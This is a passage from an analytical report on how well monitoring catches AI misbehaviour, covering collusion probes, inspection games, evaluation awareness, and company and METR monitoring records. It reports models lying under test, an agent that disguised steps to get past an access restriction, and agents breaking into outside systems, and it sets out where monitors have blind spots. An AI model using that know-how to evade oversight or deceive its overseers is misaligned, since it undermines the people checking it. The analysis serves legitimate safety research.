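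In the best-documented recent examples, including the MiniMax campaign, the organised parties were people and companies using AI models rather than the models themselves. Developers often train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation, which is legitimate when the stronger model's owner agrees. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this covertly, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It published an approximation of one of the prompts, a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned insights, which any business customer might write. The prompt became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

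If Anthropic had randomly sampled one exchange in 100,000, it would have picked up about 160 of the 16 million in these campaigns. An examiner who read those 160 separately might well have found nothing wrong with most of them.

The evidence that exposed the accounts was mostly outside the text of the exchanges. The accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the link between them harder to see, but details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, the timing fitted the company's published product plans. A group that coordinates has to share something, such as money, equipment or a timetable, and an observer may detect the group through what it shares, which isn't possible when misbehaviour is scattered.

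A shared payment card, network or start time doesn't prove that accounts are part of organised misuse, because employees of an honest firm share these too. Resellers make organised misuse even harder to distinguish from honest use. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so even accounts that clearly belonged together did not all serve the same purpose.

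Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described larger campaigns. It gives enough figures for four of them to show how much each account did on average:

| Company accused | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (busiest day) | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
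| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

A limit on each account's activity might have stopped Alibaba's accounts, although a busy software firm could plausibly send 850 requests in a day. It would not have affected accounts that sent six. According to Anthropic, the Moonshot requests came from Moonshot's customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model, while Moonshot passed their questions to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training. Anyone examining those requests would therefore have seen real questions from people who wanted answers. Anthropic now tries to attribute such accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one.

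These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and outsiders can't check them from the totals it published. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) presents them as allegations and notes that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Anthropic has long argued for restricting China's access to advanced chips, and it uses the campaigns to support that case. The main lesson for monitoring depends on Anthropic having grouped the accounts correctly, not on which company was behind which accounts.

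Anthropic's figures suggest that finding a group is easier than measuring it. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic earlier accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The September report gives a total of more than 151 million from May to July. If the earlier count was complete, at least 122 million of these must have taken place in the last eight weeks, at about 2.2 million a day. Either the campaign's pace more than tripled or Anthropic had at first found only part of it.

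### Experiments on recognising collusion

Outsiders don't know how many groups of fraudulent accounts the monitoring missed. In an experiment, researchers can measure how many colluding groups a monitor misses because they decide which agents collude. Makins and colleagues split an attack across several copies of a model. According to the summary in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), the attack got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

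*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tests called NARCBench. In its main task, a committee of four agents votes between two options, and in half the runs some of them have privately agreed to push the worse one. In another task, two agents pass hidden signals during a card game. Without help, AI judges reading the game transcripts couldn't tell colluding runs from honest ones, and even with examples to learn from, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20. The paper also uses a test environment from other researchers, in which nobody had told the agents to collude. There, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

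Another kind of monitor uses the numbers a model computes internally while it reads and writes. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers, then combine its scores for all the agents. They usually report the result as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rose and colleagues trained probes only on committees and tested them on the card game, where the best method for each of four models reached 0.99 to 1.00.

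Combining the scores is difficult because any group of agents, of any size, could be colluding, and twenty agents can form more than a million groups of two or more. The highest score works best when one member of the group stands out strongly, but averages work better when several members each stand out a little. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and signal strength, and in their experiments no method performed best on every task.

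Mohsin and Rahman asked whether such probes recognise collusion at all. They ran committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 runs, one or more agents had a private instruction to steer the vote without being noticed, and they succeeded 412 times. After the vote, a simple rule that looked for votes for the colluders' option detected collusion with an AUROC of 0.990, but it could not detect collusion before any votes were cast.

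In 57 percent of the attempts, no colluder argued for the option in public before the vote. Two AI judges that read the discussion caught 10 and 25 percent of attempts with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Mohsin and Rahman also built the best detector they could using only which option each agent supported in each round, and it caught 5 percent. They treat this as a bound on what the public record can reveal, but the judges did better, so tone or wording must have contained further evidence.

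Their strongest probe caught 86 percent at the same false-alarm rate. But in earlier tests every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method could not tell these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's own version of another published detector flagged 88 percent of colluders and 85 percent of refusers. Their strongest probe did separate the two groups, but its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was reading.

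To isolate the decision, the researchers gave agents the same instruction and let each choose whether to follow it. They then trained a new probe to distinguish the 1,802 agents that joined from the 560 that refused. The best version caught 45 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false alarm rate, and training on more examples didn't improve it. A probe that recognises instructions is still useful if an outsider has secretly given one to an agent, but it would also flag an agent that had refused.

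The same doubt applies to *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026), which looked for readable concepts in the internal state of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as it took part in NARCBench. Before replying, 86 percent of colluders had concepts of misrepresentation, concealment or remorse active. The paper's method for finding colluders needs no labelled examples. In 99 percent of the collusive runs it detected, it correctly divided the four agents into two pairs, but it could not identify which pair was colluding. NARCBench has no agents that refuse, so the results can't show how the method would treat them.

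Another approach is to measure what the group achieves. *Colosseum* (2026) compares the joint result of agents that are supposed to cooperate, for instance in arranging hospital transfers, with the best result they could have reached. It combines this gap, known as regret, with a reading of the agents' conversations. The gap exists even if every message looks innocent, but incompetence can also cause it. The harm may also have happened by the time anyone can measure the result.

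It is uncertain how far these figures apply to collusion that agents develop by themselves. Rose and colleagues' probes transferred only partly to it. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing on published examples from another team. A simple classifier that counted words reached 0.89 on those examples because the agents had discussed their collusion openly, unlike in the environment where only 2 of 229 episodes mentioned it. A company therefore can't assume that a monitor's sensitivity to one kind of collusion holds for another.

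False alarms would also be a serious problem wherever collusion is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 committees collude. A monitor that catches 45 percent of them with a 1 percent false-alarm rate flags 45 colluding committees and 999 honest ones. Investigators would have to check about 23 flagged committees to find each colluding one, and the monitor would still miss 55.

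## What happens when those being watched react to the monitoring?

Suppose the manager of the warehouse that stopped counting its stock starts patrolling the building every Friday, and after 50 patrols he hasn't seen any theft. If Fridays were typical, the rule of three would put theft on at most 6 percent of days. But the staff know when he comes and steal from Monday to Thursday, so the true figure could be 80 percent.

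Inspecting a workplace on random days would help, unless staff can see the inspector coming and stop misbehaving in time. Examiners who choose transcripts after the runs have ended have an advantage, because an agent can't tell during a run whether anyone will read its transcript. The agent could still change its behaviour because someone might read the transcript, or hide its actions more carefully.

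### When does breaking a rule pay?

Mathematicians study such situations as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone obeys rules that are profitable to break. The field began with arms control in the 1960s and now has applications in auditing and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

In a simple version, a violator gains g if the inspector misses the violation and loses L if the inspector catches it. The chance of catching one is qs, the sampling rate times the sensitivity. On average, a violation brings the violator

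(1 − qs) × g − qs × L

This is zero or less, so that the violation isn't worth the risk, when

qs ≥ g / (g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 9, the chance of catching a violation must be at least 10 percent to deter it. An inspector who recognises half of all violations (s = 0.5) must therefore examine one in five activities. If s is 0.1, the inspector must examine every activity, and if s is lower, even that is not enough. A company that reads 1 percent of transcripts with s = 0.5 would deter only a violator with at least 199 times as much to lose as to gain.

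Deterrence depends on what the violator believes q and s to be. A dummy camera deters thieves who think it is real. A hidden camera may catch many thieves without deterring any. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes an inspector who wants to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them as surely and as early as possible. Successful deterrence leaves few violations to detect, so a low count may be a sign that the inspector's deterrent worked.

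A low violation rate can tempt the inspector to stop. Suppose an inspection costs $1, catching a violation saves $20, and inspecting a violation has a 50% chance of detecting it (s = 0.5). Inspections then pay for themselves only if at least one activity in ten is a violation. If everyone obeyed the rules, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, and people would then gain by breaking the rules again. The only stable outcome is that the inspector examines one activity in five and one activity in ten is a violation. A heavier penalty wouldn't change the violation rate, because the inspector would respond by inspecting less.

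Avenhaus and colleagues discuss a solution in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. If the inspector is bound to examine slightly more than one activity in five, whatever the results, every violation becomes unprofitable. Violations then fall from 10 percent to zero with almost the same number of inspections.

After several years without a violation, a new manager might cut inspections from one activity in five to one in ten. The chance of catching a violation drops to 5 percent, and everyone with g = 1 and L = 9 now has a reason to start committing violations. The clean years couldn't show whether people were honest or were deterred by the higher inspection rate. In practice people differ in what they stand to gain and lose, so violations would probably rise gradually, but an organised group could tell all its members about the cut on the same day.

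An inspector can announce the rate of inspection without revealing the timetable. Suppose an inspector can make one visit in two days and tosses a coin to choose Monday or Tuesday. With s = 0.5, a violator who can't see the inspector has a 25 percent chance of getting caught on either day, which is more than enough to deter. But a violator who can see the inspector waits until Tuesday and breaks the rules only if the visit came on Monday. He can do this in half of all two-day periods, and the inspector never catches him.

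### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some taxpayers at random to measure evasion. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2021) examines these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. The IRS deliberately included more high earners than a simple random sample would, and 12,003 of the 105,167 taxpayers in the sample were in the top 1 percent.

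Auditors found that taxpayers had failed to report 4.0 percent of their true income. The share was around 4 to 5 percent across most of the income distribution but only 0.6 percent in the top 0.01 percent. If the auditors were equally good at finding every kind of evasion, the richest Americans evaded far less, relative to their income, than everyone else.

The IRS also runs ordinary audits, which target returns that look suspicious. In an average year, it audited about 17 percent of the top 0.01 percent of taxpayers this way and claimed an extra $967 million in tax from them. Even if everyone it didn't audit was honest, the group had evaded at least 1.2 percent of the tax it owed, whereas the random audits implied less than 0.05 percent.

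Foreign bank accounts explain part of the difference. In 2008 the government began a crackdown on hidden accounts, and more than 50,000 taxpayers joined programmes that let them disclose their accounts, pay a penalty and avoid prosecution. Auditors doing random audits had previously checked 98 of these people for undeclared accounts and flagged fewer than five. This comparison slightly understates the auditors' success, because anyone they caught would have had nothing left to disclose. But nearly 7 percent of the top 0.01 percent appear on Guyton and colleagues' lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than the random audits suggested.

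Private businesses explain another part of what audits miss. The owners of many American firms pay tax on the profits as personal income, and auditors who examined an owner usually didn't examine the firm's return. As a result, up to half of the highest earners' taxable income never received a thorough check. When the IRS directly audited a random sample of one type of these firms, it found that they had left about 20 percent of their net income unreported.

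Guyton and colleagues stress that the fault lay in how auditors examined people, not in choosing them at random. In terms of the identity, the sampling rate was adequate, but coverage and sensitivity fell sharply for the richest taxpayers. A random sample ten times as large would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

They explain this with a model in which taxpayers can pay a fixed amount to make evasion harder to detect. Suppose a scheme costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of detection from 20 percent to 1 percent, and getting caught costs twice the amount evaded. The scheme then reduces expected losses by 38 cents per dollar evaded, so it is worth buying for anyone evading more than about $130,000. More frequent audits make the scheme more attractive, and the IRS audits the rich most often.

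People can also share the cost of a scheme. In one type, groups of investors jointly owned land, gave up the right to develop it and claimed the supposed value of that right as a charitable deduction. In 2018 the deductions averaged 4.9 times what the investors had put in. Participation in such schemes rises steeply with income.

The model fits the pattern, but Guyton and colleagues couldn't observe taxpayers deciding to hide from auditors, and a business owner may benefit from a weak audit without planning to. The crackdown is better evidence that people react to monitoring. Between 2009 and 2011, as the risk of discovery rose, first-time filers disclosed $124 billion held in tax havens.

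Economists disagree about how much evasion the audits missed. In the random audits, the top 1 percent account for 11.4 percent of unreported income, and Guyton and colleagues' corrections raise that share by between 9 and 33 percentage points. In their 2021 version, they estimated that the top 1 percent failed to report over 20 percent of their own income, and that 6 percentage points of this were due to sophisticated evasion that audits missed.

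Auten and Splinter published a critique of that version, arguing that its assumptions exaggerated evasion at the top. They did not dispute that random audits miss much of this evasion, according to Reck, Risch and Zucman's *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* (2021). Much of the argument is about differences between auditors. The most thorough auditors find about three times as much evasion as the average auditor, so official statisticians multiply the detected amounts by a similar factor. Auten and Splinter object that a taxpayer with a large detected amount probably had a thorough auditor already and needs a smaller multiplier. Reck and colleagues reply that taxpayers with less thorough auditors need a larger one, so the standard method could overstate or understate evasion at the top. But when they applied the critics' multipliers to their own data, estimated evasion in the top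 1 percent fell, and they concede that their original method may overstate evasion at the very top.

Better arithmetic is unlikely to settle who is responsible for under-reported income. Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"*, point out that two thirds of estimated under-reporting never appears in the random audits, so any answer depends on assumptions. In a related dispute, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter cites earlier research that traced only 5 percent of under-reporting to the top 1 percent by *reported* income. But people who hide enough income drop out of that group, so ranking by reported income understates under-reporting at the top.

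### Models that recognise a test

AI companies measure misbehaviour partly by testing models in invented situations. A model may recognise that such a situation is a test, which is called evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better, the tests will understate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, described how OpenAI's model o3 became more aware of being tested as it was trained. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the same training run more closely. The run used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, to make the model more capable. The model also took alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend. Although the training included no such tests, the share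 of them in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over the run.

The model did not behave better as a result, and in many of the alignment tests its rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed about as high as before. In one test, where it had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately, the rate fluctuated with no significant overall change. Its reasoning included "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie", followed by a concern that a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions.

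Later training reduced misbehaviour in a test about falsifying records from 95.2 to 0.7 percent of runs, and reasoning about graders and oversight from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model had improved or had learned to leave such reasoning out of its text.

Newer models recognise tests more often. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 warns that the models don't always put their awareness into words. Anthropic therefore also examines their internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the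 share of test transcripts in which a judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice:

| Claude model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema's complaint is that the card for Mythos 5.2 doesn't say whether these choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had hardly any effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single environment for the comparison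 and calls the results very tentative.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises several studies that support this view. Sheshadri and colleagues compared models' compliance with requests when the models seemed to be under observation and when they did not, and found a gap above 1 percent in only 5 of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues found that the awareness a model states has little effect on its behaviour.

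Anthropic has tested this by suppressing a model's internal representation of being in a test. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the suppression modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offers an innocent explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots harmful requests, in real use as well.

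Recognising a test can even make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a November study by Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether models respect warnings and in similar cases from real coding work. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57 to 84 percent of test runs and 5 to 24 percent of real ones, yet they respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test. In many test runs, they misread the test's purpose. They succeeded in 61 percent of the runs where they guessed it correctly, but in only 23 percent of those where they thought it was testing resistance to malicious instructions. The test and real cases matched only approximately, but the study is a good reason not to assume that models always behave worse in real work than in tests.

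The evidence that test recognition rarely matters comes mostly from older models, and peralice's result suggests that this may change. Even so, if a model recognises only some of its tests, there is a limit to how far the measured rate of misbehaviour can fall below the true rate. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and never misbehaves in those. Testers still see its ordinary behaviour in the rest, so the true rate is the measured rate divided by 1 − *a*. The true rate is 1.7 times the measured one if *a* is 40 percent, and a thousand times if *a* is 99.9 percent. This assumes that the tests the model recognises are no more tempting than the others, which is doubtful, because a model can recognise a test by an obstacle that seems designed to provoke misbehaviour.

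### Tests built from real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to make tests that a model can't recognise as tests. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Another AI model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

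To see how recognisable these simulations were, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts as tests or real use. It classed 98.9 to 100 percent of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. It was less likely to mention unprompted that it might be in a test, doing so in 27 percent of runs in tests for scheming, 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of simulated ones.

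Because the conversations are a random sample of real use, the rate of misbehaviour in the simulation is also a forecast of the rate in real use. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for a trick in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real system.

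Coding agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. A second model, asked to pick out the real run from a pair, chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, when the simulator had the original transcript, the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can detect even simulations based on real conversations through inconsistent tool responses, and that each generation of models detects more.

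A million simulated conversations, however realistic, would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. Replaying old conversations one reply at a time also leaves out anything that several copies of a new model might start to do together.

### What is a penalty for an AI system?

Deterrence in the inspection game depends on L, the violator's loss. A thief can lose a job or go to prison, and other thieves may hear about it. A company that catches an agent can end its run, but this takes away nothing the agent is known to value. Other copies of the model won't learn of it unless somebody tells them. Nobody has measured g or L for a model, so a company can't use the formula to calculate how many transcripts it has to read.

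Models sometimes reason as if they had something to lose. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, o3 learned that a high score would prevent its release. Its awareness of the evaluation rose significantly during training in this version, but not in one where a *low* score would prevent release. The finished model misbehaved in 10.8 percent of runs, and seemed to do so at least partly to avoid such consequences. This suggests that stated consequences can influence a model.

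A model that behaves well because it expects to be checked may behave differently when it expects no check. OpenAI gives the example of a model that, while working with sensitive data, concludes that the company probably isn't keeping logs. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers it possible that models understand their monitoring better than researchers believe.

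Training is the closest thing to a penalty for an AI model. Developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and train the model to do better on them. OpenAI did this in 2026 after incidents with a model built for long tasks, and found that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

Training against detected misbehaviour can change the record without any agent fearing punishment. Suppose a model has two bad habits, each of which occurs in 100 sessions a year, and examiners read every session. They recognise the first habit 50 percent of the time and the second 1 percent of the time, so they record 51 incidents. If developers then train away the first habit, the record falls to one incident, a drop of 98 percent, while actual misbehaviour falls by half. If the training instead teaches the model to hide the first habit completely, the record also falls to one,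 but all 200 sessions still involve misbehaviour.

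## What does a clean monitoring record at an AI company cover?

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use, and reported five months of results. According to Tarre, the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions, and no real session had reached the highest severity level. OpenAI reserves that level for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model deliberately pursues an aim it hides from people.

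The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models. When a session ends, it receives the whole conversation, including the user's messages, the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their results. It looks for conduct that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules, and assigns a category and a severity level. The latest version does this within 30 minutes of the session ending. Because the review happens afterwards, it can't prevent anything an agent does during the session, although OpenAI says that faster reviews could eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

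About 1,000 sessions raised alerts of moderate severity. In many of them, OpenAI's staff were deliberately provoking misbehaviour to test the system, so the number of genuine cases is lower. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and built code in small steps so that no single step looked wrong, then switched to an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI's instructions had encouraged such workarounds, and new wording made them rarer but did not end them. All the steps were in one session, so the monitor could see the whole pattern.

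### What the zero rules out

The company in the earlier examples read one transcript in a hundred. OpenAI's monitor reads nearly every covered session, so the sampling rate is close to 1 and luck in choosing transcripts hardly matters. If the monitor recognised every serious case, a count of zero would mean that there were none in those sessions. If it recognises each one independently with probability s, it misses all of D serious cases with probability (1 − s)^D. The count of zero then rules out these numbers of cases with 95 percent confidence:

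| Chance of recognising a serious case (s) | Serious cases ruled out |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 or more |
| 0.5 | 5 or more |
| 0.1 | 29 or more |
| 0.01 | About 300 or more |
| 0.001 | About 3,000 or more |

OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real work, but results from other monitors give a rough idea. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in which monitors caught 52 percent of cases on average without access to the agent's reasoning and 80 percent with it. If OpenAI's monitor also caught 80 percent, its count of zero would be strong evidence about the sessions it read.

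A monitor that catches 80 percent of misbehaviour on average may always catch four kinds and never catch a fifth. Finding zero incidents would then put no limit on how often the fifth kind occurs. OpenAI's monitor had a perfect score in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but the company says this test is easier for the monitor than real work in several respects. Nobody has a collection of real scheming cases to test it on. Tarre also describes the latest version of the monitor, so an earlier and possibly weaker one may have reviewed some of the sessions.

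The rule of three still helps predict what the agents will do next. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, and the monitor recognises every serious case, the upper bound for the next 20 million sessions is an average of three serious cases. If the monitor recognises only half of them (s = 0.5), the upper bound is six. Neither bound applies once OpenAI replaces the model.

### Which sessions and which kinds of misbehaviour

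OpenAI says that less than 0.1 percent of its internal coding traffic is unmonitored, mainly in bespoke or local setups. With 20 million monitored sessions, that would mean up to about 20,000 unmonitored ones. The monitor raised at most one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions, so if the unmonitored sessions were typical, they would contain about one such case at most. But they may well be atypical, since engineers probably build special setups for unusual work. If 1 percent of them involved misbehaviour, there would be up to about 200 cases.

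More importantly, the figure covers only coding agents in standard internal deployments. OpenAI's models also act inside the company during training and tests. Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The 99.9 percent figure could therefore be correct and still not cover that incident. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

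OpenAI defined the severity levels in advance, and the monitor applies them to individual conversations, so a joint plan spread over many sessions might produce only moderate alerts, or none. OpenAI's investigators could search the moderate alerts for links with fairly little computation, because 1,000 sessions form only about 500,000 pairs, compared with about 200 trillion pairs for 20 million sessions. But the search could find a joint plan only if the monitor had flagged at least two of the agents involved.

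### Two counts that agree

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with further cases they had not reported. This sounds more reassuring, because if two independent observers find the same things, there is probably little left to find.

Ecologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to count animals they can't see. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a pond, mark them and put them back. They later catch 50 fish, and 10 of these have marks. The first catch seems to have included about a fifth of the fish in the pond, so the pond holds about 500. If n1 is the size of the first catch, n2 the size of the second and m the number of fish in both, the estimated total is:

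N = n1 × n2 / m

For the monitor, n1 is the number of genuine cases it flagged, n2 the number that employees reported and m the number in both groups. Suppose the monitor flagged 400 genuine cases and employees reported 20, all of which were among the 400. Then N = 400 × 20 / 20 = 400, the number the monitor flagged. Whenever the monitor flags everything that employees report, m equals n2, the two cancel out, and the formula implies that the monitor missed nothing.

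If there were few reports, this could easily be luck. A monitor that misses 14 percent of the cases employees report would still catch all of 20 reported cases about 5 percent of the time. With only five reports, a monitor that misses 45 percent would catch them all about as often. The strength of OpenAI's claim depends on how many reports there were, which Tarre doesn't say.

More reports wouldn't solve the other problem, which is that the formula assumes a fish caught the first time is as likely as any other to turn up in the second catch. Suppose there were 1,000 cases. In 400 of them, the agent did something conspicuous, such as deleting the wrong files. The monitor caught all 400, and employees reported 20 of them. In the other 600, the agent's work looked normal to both the monitor and employees. The counts are again 400, 20 and 20, so the formula again gives 400, although there were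 1,000 cases.

OpenAI's two channels probably share blind spots of this kind. Employees report what looks wrong to them, and a monitor reading the same session is likely to flag the same things. An agent that conceals its actions well would tend to escape both. If the two channels caught different things, the overlap would be small and the formula would overestimate the total, so the error can go either way. But perfect overlap doesn't rule out incidents that both channels miss.

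The comparison is better evidence about employees' reporting. In the example, they reported 20 of at least 400 cases, or at most 5 percent, which is less than the 14 percent that American hospitals' incident reporting systems captured. OpenAI did not publish figures that allow this calculation for its own staff, but it said the monitor found cases that would probably have gone unnoticed. A company that relies on staff to report misbehaving agents will probably miss some of what a monitor would catch.

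### What Anthropic covered

Anthropic also runs offline monitoring, in which software reads transcripts after the agents have finished. Its risk report of April 2026 has separate sections on this monitoring and on its use during training and evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026 after its models had broken into outside systems, Anthropic says it had overlooked evaluations in its work on containment and monitoring, especially those run by other companies. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

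Since then, Anthropic has extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its most advanced agents. That is probably a large improvement, but outsiders can't tell how large, because "most" could mean 60 percent or 99 percent.

A company can also be wrong for a long time about what its monitoring covers. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not notice the gap sooner. During those eleven months, the filters would have blocked no dangerous requests from contractors, however many they made.

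Anthropic publishes more about sensitivity. According to Charnock and colleagues, it has reported catch rates above 80 percent. In one test, the monitors it uses during training reliably detected about 90 percent of known ways of cheating. When Anthropic let a model repeatedly rewrite detected cheats to look innocent, about 40 percent dropped below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this rewriting test unrealistically hard because the model could read the monitor's reasoning between attempts. The 90 percent figure may be too optimistic because testers could include only cheats that somebody had already discovered.

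A flag is useful only if somebody acts on it. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the monitoring stages in which software summarises flagged cases and people review them. Anthropic also sometimes changes its filters without checking whether they now discard more genuine cases. In a related process that checks training tasks for flaws, it found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. Dismissing correct flags lowers r, the term in the first section's identity for the chance that a recognised case ends up in the records.

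### What METR could check

Most of these figures come from the companies themselves. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without any person's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how they use and monitor agents. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it highly robust.

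METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that it varied in quality and an attacker could disable or fool it. One of METR's researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and got past existing monitors with modest effort. However, no monitor was reading the researcher's notes, an advantage that an AI agent lacked. METR believes the monitors would otherwise have raised the alarm almost immediately. The models of early 2026 had to work through hard problems in written reasoning, so they couldn't easily have planned such an attack in private.

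This protection may already have weakened. Charnock and colleagues report that Astra, a later OpenAI model, is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and also better at controlling the content of its written reasoning.

METR's most reassuring finding was that agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company. But a company with a clean record has little reason to start an investigation, and the finding is much weaker evidence of what routine monitoring would miss before anyone became suspicious.

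The four companies had no right to approve the report, which gives it more weight than their own accounts. METR discloses the concessions it made in return for access. Any company could leave the exercise without METR announcing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth one started and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR's summary doesn't show how much of its own agents' activity Google monitors.

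### Do developers disclose their coverage?

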